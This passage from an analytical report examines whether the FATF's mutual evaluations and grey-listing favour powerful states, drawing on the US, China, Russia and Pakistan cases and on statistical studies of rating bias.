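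The Treasury presented the result as a success in a release on 6 November, more than three weeks before publication. The headline said that the FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. The FATF's summary calls that system "mature and highly capable", but adds that long-standing gaps on ownership and on the regulation of "gatekeepers", meaning the lawyers and other professionals who can open the financial system to criminals, create material deficiencies. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) led with those gaps.

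The FACT Coalition, an American alliance of groups campaigning for financial transparency, wrote before the report came out that court decisions, action in Congress and shifts in enforcement priorities would all affect how the FATF assessed the United States. The coalition's *FACT Sheets* also criticised many financial institutions for lacking adequate procedures against money from illegal gold mining. That complaint concerns banks, the part of the system where the FATF's grades are good.

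Both accounts of the 2026 report are accurate but incomplete. An evaluation produces 51 separate grades and no overall grade, so a government can publicise the nine good outcomes while its critics publicise the two bad ones. The closest thing to an overall grade is whether the FATF puts the country on a list.

The United States entered enhanced follow-up after the 2016 evaluation and had produced seven reports under it by March 2024 without ever being on the grey list. Some press reports confuse enhanced follow-up with the grey list.

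### China

The FATF adopted its evaluation of China in February 2019 and published it that April. It had asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lead the assessment team, so experts lent by other governments played a smaller part than usual. Marshall Billingslea, an American Treasury official, was the FATF's president at the time.

The assessors rated three outcomes substantial: China's understanding of its own risks, its confiscation of criminal money and its terrorist-financing prosecutions. They rated four outcomes moderate and four low. The low ratings covered the precautions taken by firms, company ownership and both kinds of financial sanctions. China lacked a complete legal basis for freezing the assets of everyone the United Nations listed, and banks learned of new listings too slowly.

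In its technical assessment, the FATF rated China compliant with seven Recommendations, largely compliant with 15, partially compliant with 12 and non-compliant with six. The six included those on company ownership and non-financial businesses. The United States had also been rated non-compliant on company ownership in 2016. The FATF put China in enhanced follow-up, as it had the United States.

The FATF has since raised about half of China's 18 weak grades in follow-up reports. China also changed its laws on several of the points the assessors had criticised. Since March 2021 it has been a crime to launder the proceeds of one's own offence; earlier law covered only people who laundered money for others. In November 2024 China began requiring companies, except some small firms, to file the names of their beneficial owners with the authorities. A revised Anti-Money Laundering Law took effect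 on 1 January 2025 and imposes duties on estate agents, accountants, lawyers and dealers in precious metals.

China began requiring companies to report their owners about four months before FinCEN exempted American companies from doing so. The FATF has not yet rated how well the Chinese rules work, because China's fifth-round evaluation is still to come.

### How close each country came to referral

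The next table sets each country's grades against the tests that applied at the time.

| What the FATF counts | Fourth-round test | United States, 2016 | China, 2019 | Fifth-round test | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak technical grades | 20 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Weak grades among the big six | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 at most |
| Outcomes low or moderate | 9, with at least 2 low | 3 | 8 | Same | 2 |
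| Outcomes low | 6 | 1 | 4 | Same | 2 |

In 2016 the ten weak American grades were on Recommendations 1, 10, 12, 16, 20, 22, 23, 24, 25 and 28. Two of these, Recommendation 10 on customer checks and Recommendation 20 on reports of suspicious transactions, are among the big six. The country was ten grades short of the main technical threshold but only one short of the big-six threshold. If the assessors had also found its record-keeping rules partially compliant, for example, the United States would have gone to the ICRG. The low grade on ownership, by far the most serious finding, did not count toward the big-six threshold. The 2020 upgrade on Recommendation 10 widened the big-six margin to two.

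The big-six figure for 2026 is inferred from the type of follow-up. The FATF gave the United States three years in enhanced follow-up. If the country had failed a referral test, it would have had one year of observation by the ICRG instead, so it can have received no more than two weak grades among the six.

China was much closer to being referred. In 2019 it was two weak grades short of the main technical threshold and one short on the big six, where its weak grades were on Recommendation 3, the crime of money laundering, and Recommendation 6, sanctions against terrorists. It was also one short of the threshold for outcomes rated low or moderate, and two short of the threshold for outcomes rated low. If the assessors had rated any one of its three substantial outcomes moderate, China would have been referred, and it would have been given priority because of the size of its financial sector.

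A margin of one grade gives a government a strong reason to contest its draft report, but it isn't evidence that China did so or that the assessors gave way. A few friendly members cannot secure an upgrade in the plenary, so any favour would probably have had to come earlier, from the assessment team. Because the IMF played a leading role, simple deference by fellow members is a less likely explanation than it would be elsewhere.

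China's 18 weak grades would have been four too many under the fifth-round test. A great power can therefore fail under the lower threshold, although the change makes no difference to one with the American pattern of grades. After the re-ratings, China would pass with about nine weak grades. But a new evaluation starts afresh and applies the tightened rules on ownership. If China fails in a report adopted in 2027, its grades could not lead to a listing before 2028.

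### Countries on the list with similar gaps

Bolivia has been on the grey list since June 2025. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists its remaining tasks, which include supervising estate agents, lawyers and accountants according to risk, and punishing companies that break the rules on beneficial ownership. The United States has not brought most of those professions under comprehensive rules. By February 2026 the FATF was crediting Bolivia with steps to make its ownership information accurate and up to date, which it told the United States to do ten months later.

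At the October plenary that adopted the American report, the FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list, Newsroom America reports. Bolivia stayed on the list. FinCEN, which had exempted American companies from reporting their owners, then advised American financial institutions to consider the FATF's stance towards the listed countries when reviewing their own precautions.

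Bolivia's case shows how differently the FATF can treat the same fault, but it doesn't show that the Bolivian and American systems deserved the same treatment overall. An action plan lists only what a country still has to fix. Bolivia's also requires it to make sure that investigators can use special techniques in money-laundering cases, whereas American investigators are among the most capable the FATF has assessed.

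South Africa is a better match for China. Its 2021 evaluation had 20 weak technical grades out of 40, two more than China's, and rated all 11 outcomes low or moderate, compared with eight for China. South Africa failed the tests, went before the ICRG, went through its year of observation and was on the grey list by early 2023, despite its seat in the plenary. China stayed in enhanced follow-up. South Africa's grades were worse, so its listing does not prove unequal treatment, but on the technical side the gap was only two grades.

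Belgium shows that a small rich member can also avoid referral under these tests. In its fifth-round report, the FATF rated Belgium moderate on nine of the 11 outcomes, substantial on the other two, and compliant or largely compliant on 33 Recommendations, according to ACAMS (2025). Nine outcomes rated moderate or low are enough for referral if at least two are low. None of Belgium's was low, so it avoided referral on that test for reasons unrelated to its size.

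### Frank grades and a light consequence

The FATF's assessors seem to have been willing to criticize the United States. They gave it the lowest possible grade on Outcome 5 in both 2016 and 2026, and in the second report they told the government to undo a policy it had just made permanent. IMF staff pointed to the same weakness in *United States*, a technical note from the IMF's own examination of the financial system, writing that the country had yet to address the ownership gaps in its most recent FATF evaluation. The IMF was partly relying on the FATF's findings, so its note supports them but is not a fully independent check.

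Any leniency is more likely to be in the middling grades, where assessors have to decide how much a gap matters. The ratings on Recommendation 24 are the obvious ones to compare. China had no central record of beneficial owners in 2019, and the United States had none for domestic companies in 2026. Both required their banks to identify owners, but the FATF rated China non-compliant and the United States partially compliant.

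The two cases are similar enough to raise a suspicion of unequal treatment, but two differences keep them from confirming it. The United States was assessed under a stricter version of the Recommendation, which makes its better grade harder to explain, but it still had a small register for foreign companies, which makes the grade easier to explain. The grade had no effect on referral in any case, because Recommendation 24 is outside the big six, partially compliant and non-compliant ratings count the same, and the United States was five grades short of the technical threshold.

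It is easier to establish that the United States faced a light consequence than that its grades were lenient. In *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER*, published while the evaluation was still under way, the Money Laundering Bulletin asked whether the FATF would ever grey-list the United States. The plenary never had to decide, because the grades the country then received did not meet the tests for referral. The FATF made no exception for the United States, since a small island with the same grades would not have been referred either. The United States benefited from tests that ignore a single grave fault, which some members had refused to change.

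The evidence for China is thinner. Its 2019 report was severe, with more low grades than the American one, and the tests again produced no referral. But China came so close to referral that a small error in its favour, deliberate or not, would have been enough to change the result. There is no way to tell whether such an error occurred from only one evaluation on the current scale.

Peer pressure had some effect even without a listing. Congress named compliance with international standards against money laundering as one of the purposes of the Corporate Transparency Act, four years after the FATF had published its worst grades for the United States. The Treasury's rule for banks also closed a gap that the assessors had criticised. But the pressure could not stop a later government that did not want the reform from reversing it. The reversal could lower one technical grade by at most two steps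 from largely compliant, and it lowered that grade by only one.

The United States now has until late 2029 to restore reporting on American owners. If it doesn't, the FATF's next step is a high-level mission to Washington.

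## Statistical studies of bias in FATF ratings and lists

One country's grades may reflect something peculiar to it, so the reports on the United States and China cannot settle whether the FATF's assessors are lenient towards powerful states. A pattern across many countries is stronger evidence. Littrell (2021), in *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments*, examined the grades of all 106 jurisdictions with a fourth-round evaluation by April 2021. He concluded that the ratings appear heavily biased in favour of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and biased against small islands and countries with black majorities.

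Littrell worked at the Central Bank of The Bahamas, though he wrote in a personal capacity. The FATF had grey-listed the Bahamas and removed it from the list by the time he collected his data. He therefore had some interest in the result, but he published his coefficients in full, and some of them undercut his conclusions.

### Good laws and poor results, or the reverse

Littrell turned each grade into a number from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) and squared it, so a non-compliant grade counts as 16 and a partially compliant one as 9. He averaged the squares for each country and ranked the countries twice, once on technical compliance and once on effectiveness. Other scoring methods produced almost the same rankings.

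The two rankings disagree most about these ten jurisdictions:

| Jurisdiction | Technical rank, out of 106 | Effectiveness rank, out of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanuatu | 9 | 102 |
| Mauritius | 10 | 82 |
| Cayman Islands | 4 | 74 |
| Iceland | 10 | 78 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7 | 74 |
| United States | 77 | 4 |
| Australia | 81 | 13 |
| New Zealand | 72 | 6 |
| Canada | 83 | 24 |
| Switzerland | 55 | 8 |

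The first five are all small islands, and four of the other five are the large English-speaking countries that Littrell calls "white ex-colonies". Those four had a median technical rank of 79, close to the median of 80 for 15 poor countries with black majorities, nearly all in sub-Saharan Africa. But the four had a median effectiveness rank of 9.5, compared with 90 for the 15 poor countries.

The gap may be a sign of favouritism, which should appear mostly in the effectiveness grades because results are harder to judge than statutes. Littrell adds that the secretariat and the plenary can adjust these grades, and that countries outside the FATF usually learn of the changes only after the decision.

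However, his method exaggerates the gap. He took his grades from the FATF's running table of fourth-round ratings, which combines technical grades that countries have since improved with effectiveness grades from the original evaluation. The improvements can be large. In *No Country for Dirty Money*, a working paper covering almost every country, Fracassi, Lee and Roukny found that average technical scores rise by 0.34 to 0.44 of a grade in the three years or so after an evaluation, but by only 0.07 in the roughly seven years before the next one.

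Countries on the grey list have the strongest reason to seek upgrades. The FATF had listed all five small islands in the table before Littrell's cut-off date, and Mauritius and the Cayman Islands were still on the list at that date. Laws that Vanuatu passed after a bad evaluation probably contributed a good deal to its 9th place, while its 102nd place reflects what the assessors found during that evaluation. The United States has never been on the list and had less reason to change its statutes. Part of the gap may therefore come from unequal pressure after the evaluation rather than from the assessors' opinions. Rerunning the comparison with each country's original technical grades would show how much of the gap this explains.

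### What the regressions show

Littrell then used regression to estimate how each characteristic of a country is related to its rank when the others are held constant. Rank 1 is the best, so a negative coefficient means a better rank. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Characteristic | Technical rank | Effectiveness rank | Effectiveness rank, allowing for black-majority status |
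|---|---|---|---|
| Size of economy (log of GDP) | −5.76* | −1.90 | −1.62 |
| Income (log of GDP per head) | −8.12* | −11.91* | −7.23* |
| One of the four ex-colonies | +58* | −16 | −18 |
| Small island | −15 | +33* | +20* |
| Technical rank | | +0.30* | +0.27* |
| Black majority | | | +22* |
| Share of variation explained | 44% | 74% | 78% |

In the middle column, doubling a country's income per head improves its effectiveness rank by about eight places, while doubling the size of its economy improves it by only about one, which is too little to distinguish from chance. If assessors deferred to economic weight itself, the size of the economy would probably have a larger effect.

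The result for the four ex-colonies is weaker than Littrell's summary suggests. Their 16-place advantage in effectiveness is not statistically significant, and it appears only when they are compared with countries of the same size and income whose laws are equally weak. The four countries stand out for their weak laws, which rank 58 places worse than expected. This lowers their effectiveness rank by about 17 places (0.30 × 58) and cancels the advantage, so they rank for effectiveness almost exactly where their size and income alone would put them. This would be favouritism only if such weak laws should have lowered their effectiveness grades further. That is a reasonable view, but the regression cannot establish it.

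The evidence of a penalty for small islands is much stronger. The penalty is 33 places at a given technical rank, or about 28 if the islands' better laws count in their favour. It shrinks to 20 when Littrell adds black-majority status, which itself carries a penalty of 22 places. Many of the islands have black majorities, so the two effects are hard to separate. Littrell stresses that a racial difference in ratings does not prove racism, because the regressions include no independent measure of how well each country fights money laundering.

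The sample is also small and poorly suited to studying how great powers are treated. The regressions cover only the 61 jurisdictions with white or black majorities, which excludes China. Only four countries determine the ex-colony estimate, and one of them, New Zealand, is not a great power. Littrell concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of "data torture" for running five or six variables on so few countries.

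His figures for the FATF's older European members also suggest that power does not explain the ratings. Seven of them, including Britain, Italy and Spain, had a median technical rank of 15 and a median effectiveness rank of 8. They did well on both, as rich countries with good laws presumably should. Iceland is also a rich European country with a seat in the plenary, but its ranks are similar to those of Trinidad and Tobago, so the seat did not help it much, and its very small size may have hurt it.

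### Capacity or favour

Fracassi and colleagues averaged each country's grades on a scale from 1 to 4 and found that doubling income per head goes with a gain of 0.16 to 0.27 points, and doubling population with a gain of 0.05 to 0.15. They suggest a more innocent explanation than bias, which is that fighting money laundering has high fixed costs that small or poor countries struggle to meet.

Suppose every country needs at least 20 analysts to read banks' reports of suspicious transactions. A country of 100 million people would need one analyst for every 5 million residents, while an island of 100,000 would need one for every 5,000, drawn from people who could otherwise be teaching, nursing or running a bank. Assessors also want to see investigations and convictions, but a country that small may go a year or two without a serious case to prosecute, however good its police are.

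Deference to large states would produce the same coefficients. Population would have a positive effect if big countries spread their costs over more people, but also if assessors hesitated to offend them.

Fracassi and colleagues tested two variables more closely related to influence. Neither membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that overlaps heavily with the FATF, nor trade as a share of GDP had a significant effect. The OECD result counts a little against the idea that membership in such groups leads to better ratings. The trade variable barely measures leverage, because it shows how much a country depends on trade, and the United States scores low on it because of its large domestic market. A test of leverage would need to measure how much the other members depend on the country under review. A test of alliances would need data on military pacts or on how closely governments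 vote together at the United Nations. Neither Littrell nor Fracassi and colleagues include such measures.

### Do large states enforce better than their laws suggest?

The obvious defence of the American ranks is that well-funded prosecutors with wide powers can make up for gaps in the law. Vanuatu could not match the number of American money-laundering convictions, whatever laws it had.

Littrell reads such figures differently. Banks in the United States and other rich Western countries pay most of the world's large money-laundering fines, and he takes this to show that a great deal of dirty money flows through these countries. Both readings could be right, since many fines or convictions can result from good enforcement or from a lot of laundering. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much dirty money passes through each country, so researchers cannot compare convictions with the number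 of crimes. Littrell also allows that dirty money may be a larger share of the money in non-white countries, even though white-majority countries have more dirty money in total.

An outside measure of how well controls work would help. The best one in his paper comes from the academics Findley, Nielson and Sharman, who approached every bank with an address on SWIFT, the international payments messaging network. They posed as customers who presented varying risks of money laundering or terrorist financing, and recorded whether each bank asked for proper documents, offered an account without them, or did not respond.

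The results for 87 countries do not match the FATF's grades well. Littrell examined the FATF's 15 original members, ten of which the FATF had graded for effectiveness by April 2021. Nine of those ten were in the top quarter of the FATF's ranking. In the ranking based on the banks' behaviour, five of the 15 were in the top quarter and seven were in the bottom half. In France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, none of the banks' responses counted as compliant.

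This finding is awkward for the FATF, but it concerns only one of the 11 fourth-round outcomes, which covers precautions by banks and other firms. A country with careless banks can still have excellent prosecutors. A fairer test would compare the banks' behaviour with the grade on that outcome alone. The United States received only a moderate grade on it in 2016, so the FATF was not claiming that American firms were especially careful.

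Other work that Littrell cites supports some FATF grades and casts doubt on others. Nershi searched cryptocurrency exchanges for suspicious trades kept just below the size that triggers checks, and found plenty in Japan and Britain but very few in the United States. That supports the defence of the American grades, at least for this one market, by giving some reason to believe that American enforcement is better than American law. Riccardi found that the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Austria and several other European countries have good transparency rules on paper and fairly good FATF scores, but unusually opaque companies in practice. This gives some reason to doubt that the western European grades are fully deserved. Neither finding covers enough of what the FATF grades to correct for capacity in a regression.

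### Which states the FATF has listed

In January 2023 the trade press reported that none of the 65 jurisdictions on the FATF's grey or black lists between 2010 and 2020 belonged to the G7, and that only two, Argentina and Türkiye, belonged to the G20. The G20 figure should be at least three, because Indonesia is also a member and was on the lists until 2015. By the same count, 28 of the 65 were in the bottom half of the world by economic output. The other 37 were in the top half or unranked, so the lists did not consist mainly of the smallest economies.

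By mid-2025 the total had reached 87, and 12 of the countries then on the grey list were African, according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags*. The list has since shrunk, from 24 jurisdictions before the FATF's October 2025 decisions (Hong Kong Security Bureau, 2025) to 22 in June 2026 (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). *International cooperation* (2026), by Finland's financial regulator FIN-FSA, reports four removals and no additions in October 2026, which leaves 18. Only four of those are African: Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan.

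| Grey list | Jurisdictions | G7 members | FATF member countries | EU members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 19 | None | None | None |
| October 2025, before that month's removals | 24 | None | South Africa | Bulgaria |
| June 2026 | 22 | None | None | Bulgaria |
| October 2026 | 18 | None | None | None |

The snapshots understate how often the FATF has listed its own members. Argentina and Türkiye were members when it listed them, as was Iceland in 2019, and South Africa was on the list from 2023 to 2025. The FATF has listed four of the 12 G20 countries outside the G7 (Argentina, Indonesia, South Africa and Türkiye). That share, a third, is not far below the worldwide rate of 87 out of just over 200 jurisdictions.

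Ties to powerful members have not always protected jurisdictions from listing either. Bulgaria belongs to the European Union, whose Commission sits in the FATF plenary, but it still spent three years on the list. Croatia, another EU member, was on the list until 2025. Britain has a seat and belongs to the G7, yet the FATF has listed several British territories, including the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands.

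These cases show that the FATF does not shield all its members and their associates from listing. They do not show how it would treat the very largest economies, because none of the listed states is one. The absence of G7 countries from the lists is not evidence of bias at the listing stage either, since a country is normally listed only after it fails the referral tests. Evidence of such bias would require a G7 country that failed the tests and was not listed, and the United States did not fail them.

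Timing explains some of the April 2021 figures. A random draw of 19 from the 106 jurisdictions in Littrell's data would have included about five FATF members. But nine members, among them France, Germany, Japan and South Africa, had not yet received a fourth-round evaluation, so their grades could not have put them on the list. Littrell finds it curious that the FATF examined so many tiny states before these large ones, but Fracassi and colleagues found that the best predictor of when a country is evaluated is when it was evaluated in the previous round. A poor previous score brings the date forward slightly, while wealth, size and trade made no difference.

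### How to separate bias from capacity

The FATF's files already contain most of what a better study needs. A researcher with access to the drafts of its reports could check whether ratings rise more often between the first and last versions for powerful states than for weak ones. Each country would be compared with itself, so differences in wealth would matter much less, though they would still have some effect because a government with more lawyers can write better replies to a draft. The researcher would therefore have to read the replies and judge whether new evidence justified each change. This method would also miss any deference in the first draft.

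Blind re-rating could detect favouritism towards powerful states. Independent experts would receive the assessors' factual findings without the country's name or grade, and would award their own grade. If they consistently graded powerful states lower than the FATF had, and weak states about the same, favouritism would be the most likely explanation. But the findings themselves can identify the country. A report that describes 50 states registering companies is almost certainly about the United States. The FATF also tells assessors to weigh each gap by the country's risks, so removing all the context would also remove some of what the grade is supposed to reflect.

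An experiment with invented reports would avoid the need to disguise real countries. Trained assessors would all grade the same description of a company register, but half would be told that it belongs to a large economy with a seat in the FATF and half that it belongs to a small island outside it. The text would have to give both countries the same risks. Because assessors would be assigned a version at random, a difference in average grades would be the effect of the country label. The experiment would measure assessors' prejudice but not the effect of government pressure, since no government would complain about an invented country's grade.

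Published grades allow an easier test. In the fourth round, a country with 20 or more weak technical grades was referred to the ICRG. If assessors or members raise grades to spare certain countries, unusually many of those countries should have 18 or 19 weak grades and very few should have 20 or 21. China had 18 and South Africa had 20, but two countries are too few to show a pattern. The threshold has since fallen to 15, which makes the test much better. A cluster produced by manipulation should move down to 13 or 14, whereas one that merely reflects how compliance is distributed should stay at 18 or 19.

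Even a cluster that moved would not by itself show favouritism, because a government that expects to fail narrowly may rush through two laws before the assessors arrive, which is what the FATF wants. The Inter-American Development Bank paper *Do Warnings Change Behavior* warns that these early reforms distort estimates of how a listing affects a country's finances. Favouritism would be a better explanation only if powerful states clustered below the line more than weak ones, and if their grades had improved late in the drafting with no change in the law.

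The Basel Institute on Governance's *How to predict "grey listing" for money laundering failures* (2023) introduced a method for predicting which countries the FATF might list. Researchers could test the lists for bias by looking for powerful states that such a method flags but the FATF does not list. If the predictions are based on the FATF's own grades, this test could reveal favouritism in the decision to list, but any favouritism in the grades would also affect the predictions.

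All the tests that use real countries are limited by the small number of great powers. If assessors favour only the United States and China, a sample of 200 countries contains just two relevant cases, too few to learn much from a regression. Statistics can show whether small islands do worse than they should, and Littrell's results give reason to suspect that they do. For the largest states, the drafts of a handful of evaluations would be more informative than another regression on the published grades.

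## Russia's suspension from the FATF without grey-listing

There are too few great powers for statistics to show much about them, but the FATF has punished one, Russia. It suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had never suspended a member before. The FATF has not put Russia on its grey list or black list since the invasion, although Ukraine has been asking it to blacklist Russia since April 2022.

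### From restrictions to suspension

The FATF first imposed partial restrictions on Russia in June 2022, barring it from leadership and advisory roles and from decisions on standards, peer reviews, governance and membership. Russia could also no longer supply assessors or reviewers for other countries' evaluations, according to Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. In October 2022 the FATF added restrictions, including a ban on joining its project teams.

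The suspension took away most of Russia's remaining rights as a member. Russia cannot attend FATF meetings, see documents reserved for members or contribute to the FATF's work. According to the law firm Debevoise, it may still take part in the process for deciding whether it has fixed the faults in its own system. Russia still has to meet the FATF's standards and pay its dues.

In its statement on the suspension, the FATF (2023) condemned the war and expressed concern about cyberattacks from Russia and reports of arms trading with countries under United Nations sanctions. It said Russia's actions ran counter to the FATF's core principles and were a "gross violation" of the members' commitment to cooperation and mutual respect. It did not mention any rating or any Recommendation that Russia had failed to meet. The FATF was punishing Russia for its war, and its findings against Russia did not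 come from a peer review. The suspension shows that members can discipline a powerful member, but it is weak evidence of how strictly assessors would grade one.

The FATF considers at each plenary whether to lift or change the restrictions. In June 2026 it announced that the suspension still stood, and it left the suspension in place at the October plenary.

Russia remains a full member of the Eurasian Group, one of the FATF's nine regional bodies. In June 2024 Rosfinmonitoring, Russia's financial intelligence agency, pointed out that Russia held the group's presidency, according to Report.az's *FATF maintains Russia's suspended membership status* (2024). Russia was therefore presiding over the body that had taken over the follow-up to Russia's own evaluation.

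### How suspension differs from listing

Suspension takes away a member's say in the organisation but requires nothing of banks. Debevoise advised that it should have no direct effect on businesses. According to Вести.ru's *FATF*, Rosfinmonitoring has stressed that the suspension imposes no restrictions on financial institutions in Russia or abroad.

A listing is a warning to banks and other governments about a country's financial system. NYU's *The Financial Action Task Force Evaluation of Russia*, a commentary written before Russia's 2019 evaluation, pointed out that a poor result could lead to grey-listing. Other members might eventually require their banks to take special steps when dealing with Russian banks, which would make international business more expensive for Russia.

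At the plenary that suspended Russia, the FATF put South Africa on the grey list but did not suspend it. Until its delisting in 2025, South Africa could take part in decisions on other countries' listings while the FATF warned banks about its own system. Russia could not take part in those decisions, but its banks faced no such warning.

Elisa de Anda Madrazo, then the FATF's president, used this distinction to explain why Russia was not on the black list. She said that suspension and listing are "independent processes" (O'Donoghue 2025, *FATF explains why it has not blacklisted Russia*). The FATF, she said, lists a country because of deficiencies it has identified in the country's system, and then works with the country to fix them.

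The FATF has also warned about Russia without listing it. In February 2024 it named three risks: Russia's growing financial ties with countries under FATF countermeasures, the financing of weapons proliferation, and cyberattacks, including ransomware (FATF, 2024). It urged all governments to stay vigilant and noted that many members were taking their own measures. But it did not ask for any particular checks on Russian banks, which it would have done if it had blacklisted Russia.

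### Russia's ratings against the listing tests

Russia's grades were far too good for referral to the ICRG. The 2019 grades below come from FATF's *The Russian Federation's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019), and the later ones from FATF's *Russian Federation's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024).

| What the FATF counts | Fourth-round test | Russia, 2019 | Fifth-round test | Russia, after re-rating |
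|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak technical grades | 20 | 5 | 15 | 3 |
| Weak grades among the big six | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Outcomes low or moderate | 9, with at least 2 low | 5, none low | Same | Not re-rated |
| Outcomes low | 6 | 0 | Same | Not re-rated |

On these measures Russia did better than China in the same year. It also had half as many weak technical grades as the United States in 2016, and it earned a substantial grade on company ownership, the weak point of both China and the United States. The assessors gave Russia high grades for its use of financial intelligence and its prosecutions of terrorist financing. They were less impressed by its pursuit of complex money-laundering cases, especially those involving money sent abroad, and they found its penalties for banks too weak to deter. The FATF put Russia in regular follow-up, a lighter track than either country received.

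The Eurasian Group ran the re-rating after the suspension. The reviewers came from Uzbekistan, India and China, and an official of the group's secretariat coordinated the review. Eurasian Group's *Russian Federation* (2023) sets out their reasoning. In 2019 Russian firms could take up to two days to freeze the assets of people on the United Nations' terrorism lists, but the FATF standard calls for freezing "without delay". Under an amended law, Rosfinmonitoring has four hours to notify firms of a new name, and the firms have another 20 hours to act. If the notice arrives after closing time, the 20 hours start only when the firm reopens. The reviewers called this a minor fault, since a closed firm serves no customers. They also found that the duty of private individuals to freeze assets was still unclear, called that minor too, and raised the grade from partially to largely compliant.

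The review that gave Russia these upgrades also lowered it from compliant to partially compliant on Recommendation 15, which covers new technologies, including virtual assets. A sceptic might still discount the upgrades, because India and China were later among the countries reported to have opposed a blacklisting. Even without the three upgrades, however, Russia would have had six weak grades, far below the threshold of 15.

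A bigger problem is that the effectiveness ratings date from 2019, and nobody has revised them since the invasion. The technical grades are newer but cover only the law. In December 2023 the Eurasian Group raised Russia's grade for sanctions against weapons proliferation, and two months later the FATF warned of proliferation-financing risks connected with Russia. The grade and the warning could both be right, because a government can have an adequate sanctions law and still trade with the countries it is meant to isolate.

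### Ukraine's campaign for blacklisting

Ukraine has no seat in the FATF, but it belongs to a regional body and so can nominate another country for review. Olga Polyakova, a deputy governor of Russia's central bank, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that Russia had been nominated for the FATF's lists 14 times. The Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ reported her remarks in *Банк России готовится к комиссии ФАТФ в 2028 году* (2026). The FATF held 14 regular plenaries between June 2022 and October 2026, so her figure would mean one attempt at every meeting. Polyakova called the nominations politicised and said they had no formal grounds.

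Ukraine's case rests on what Russia has done since 2022. The Ukrainian finance ministry's statement *Ministry of Finance urges the FATF to blacklist russia*, issued some months after the suspension, accuses Russia of trading arms in breach of United Nations sanctions and of failing to stop terrorist and criminal groups from moving money through its cryptocurrency exchanges. The second charge has some support, since Recommendation 15 is the one on which the Eurasian Group marked Russia down.

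The FATF did not add Russia to its black list. Mind.ua's *FATF has once again ignored Ukraine's demand* describes a refusal in October 2023, and the best-reported refusal came in October 2024. *Russia not added to FATF's "blacklist" again* (Vinokurov, 2024) cites people familiar with the 2024 meeting who said that members had failed to reach consensus. Ukraine's economy ministry said the same publicly a few days later.

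The opponents' names come mainly from a Reuters story reproduced in Comsure's *Russia FATF's 'blacklisting' rejected by China, India and others* (2024). Three unnamed sources told Reuters that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries that rejected the proposal, and two of them also named Brazil. One source gave a milder account, saying that members had postponed the decision so they could gather more evidence. The FATF declined to comment.

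Many other outlets carried similar lists, but these probably add little independent confirmation. Ukranews' *Russia not included in "black list" of FATF* repeats the Reuters names alongside an account from Ilya Shumanov, a former director of Transparency International Russia. He cited a single source at the plenary, who described resistance from the Gulf states and from the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia. According to Euromaidan Press' *Politico*, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, the Ukrainian president's commissioner for sanctions, named the same four countries as Reuters to Politico. He spoke on the record, but as an official of the government whose request had failed. The FATF does not publish members' positions, and none of these accounts includes a document that would confirm them.

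It is much more certain that consensus failed than that any particular country blocked it. If the Reuters list is right, though, enough countries objected to stop a blacklisting, whether that takes one objection, as the Kyiv Independent wrote, or three or four.

Ukraine's finance ministry also alleged that Russia had pressured other governments by threatening to change major trade and defence deals with India, appealing to China and Saudi Arabia to protect their trade relations, and pressing African states to confirm its observer status in their regional body. If true, this would be direct evidence of a powerful state using its influence to avoid a listing, but the allegation comes from a government at war with Russia.

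### The European Union's own listing

The European Commission, which has a seat in the FATF, eventually acted without it. After repeated calls from EU lawmakers (RBC-Ukraine, *EU to blacklist Russia over money laundering*, 2025), the Commission added Russia to the EU's own list of high-risk countries on 3 December 2025. Its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/46* (2025) did this by creating a category for countries that the FATF has suspended but not listed. Banks in the EU must make extra checks on business with countries on the EU list.

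The Commission did its own assessment and found that Russia fell short of FATF standards in several important areas. One was the independence of its financial intelligence unit, according to *Russia added to the EU's 'blacklist' of money-laundering jurisdictions*, an analysis by the Polish research centre OSW. In 2019 the FATF rated Russia compliant with the Recommendation that covers such units, and it has not changed that rating.

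Russia's agency may have lost independence since 2019, the FATF's assessors may have been too generous, or the Commission may have been too severe. The EU had been imposing sanctions on Russia for years by then, so it was hardly a neutral examiner. Still, the disagreement between the FATF and the Commission weakens any claim that Russia's good FATF grades prove its system is sound today.

### Pakistan and the nomination route

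The FATF can grey-list a country even if it has good grades. It can do so because members believe the country poses a serious risk, before any evaluation on the current scale has confirmed it. In June 2018 the FATF grey-listed Pakistan after a nomination that the United States had requested. Pakistan's regional body did not publish a full set of fourth-round grades for the country until October 2019.

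As worded, the nomination rule would seem to cover Russia too. One ground for nomination is that a country appears to pose a substantial risk, and the FATF itself cited the "gravity" of the risks from Russia in its 2024 statement. De Anda Madrazo's explanation that listing follows from identified deficiencies accurately describes the usual route, but it doesn't explain why members could not use nomination instead.

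Pakistan is not a perfect match for Russia, however. Pakistan's grades, which appeared after its nomination, were bad enough to fail the referral tests and confirmed that its controls were weak. Russia's most recent grades were good, and a member that doubted the evidence could cite them. Pakistan also agreed to an action plan, as countries on the grey list must. Russia would have had to accept a plan from a body that had just suspended it, which may be one reason Ukraine asked for the black list instead.

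The nominations against Pakistan and Russia also had very different backers. The United States, the most powerful member, was behind the nomination against Pakistan. China, a close partner of Pakistan with a seat in the plenary, evidently did not keep up an objection. The nominations against Russia came from Ukraine, a non-member that was at war with it. Many FATF members support Ukraine, but that was not enough to overcome the reported opposition. The comparison suggests that a nomination's success depends heavily on which states want it and which are willing to resist it, though two cases cannot show how much of the difference was due to power and how much to the evidence.

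### Why the FATF suspended Russia but did not list it

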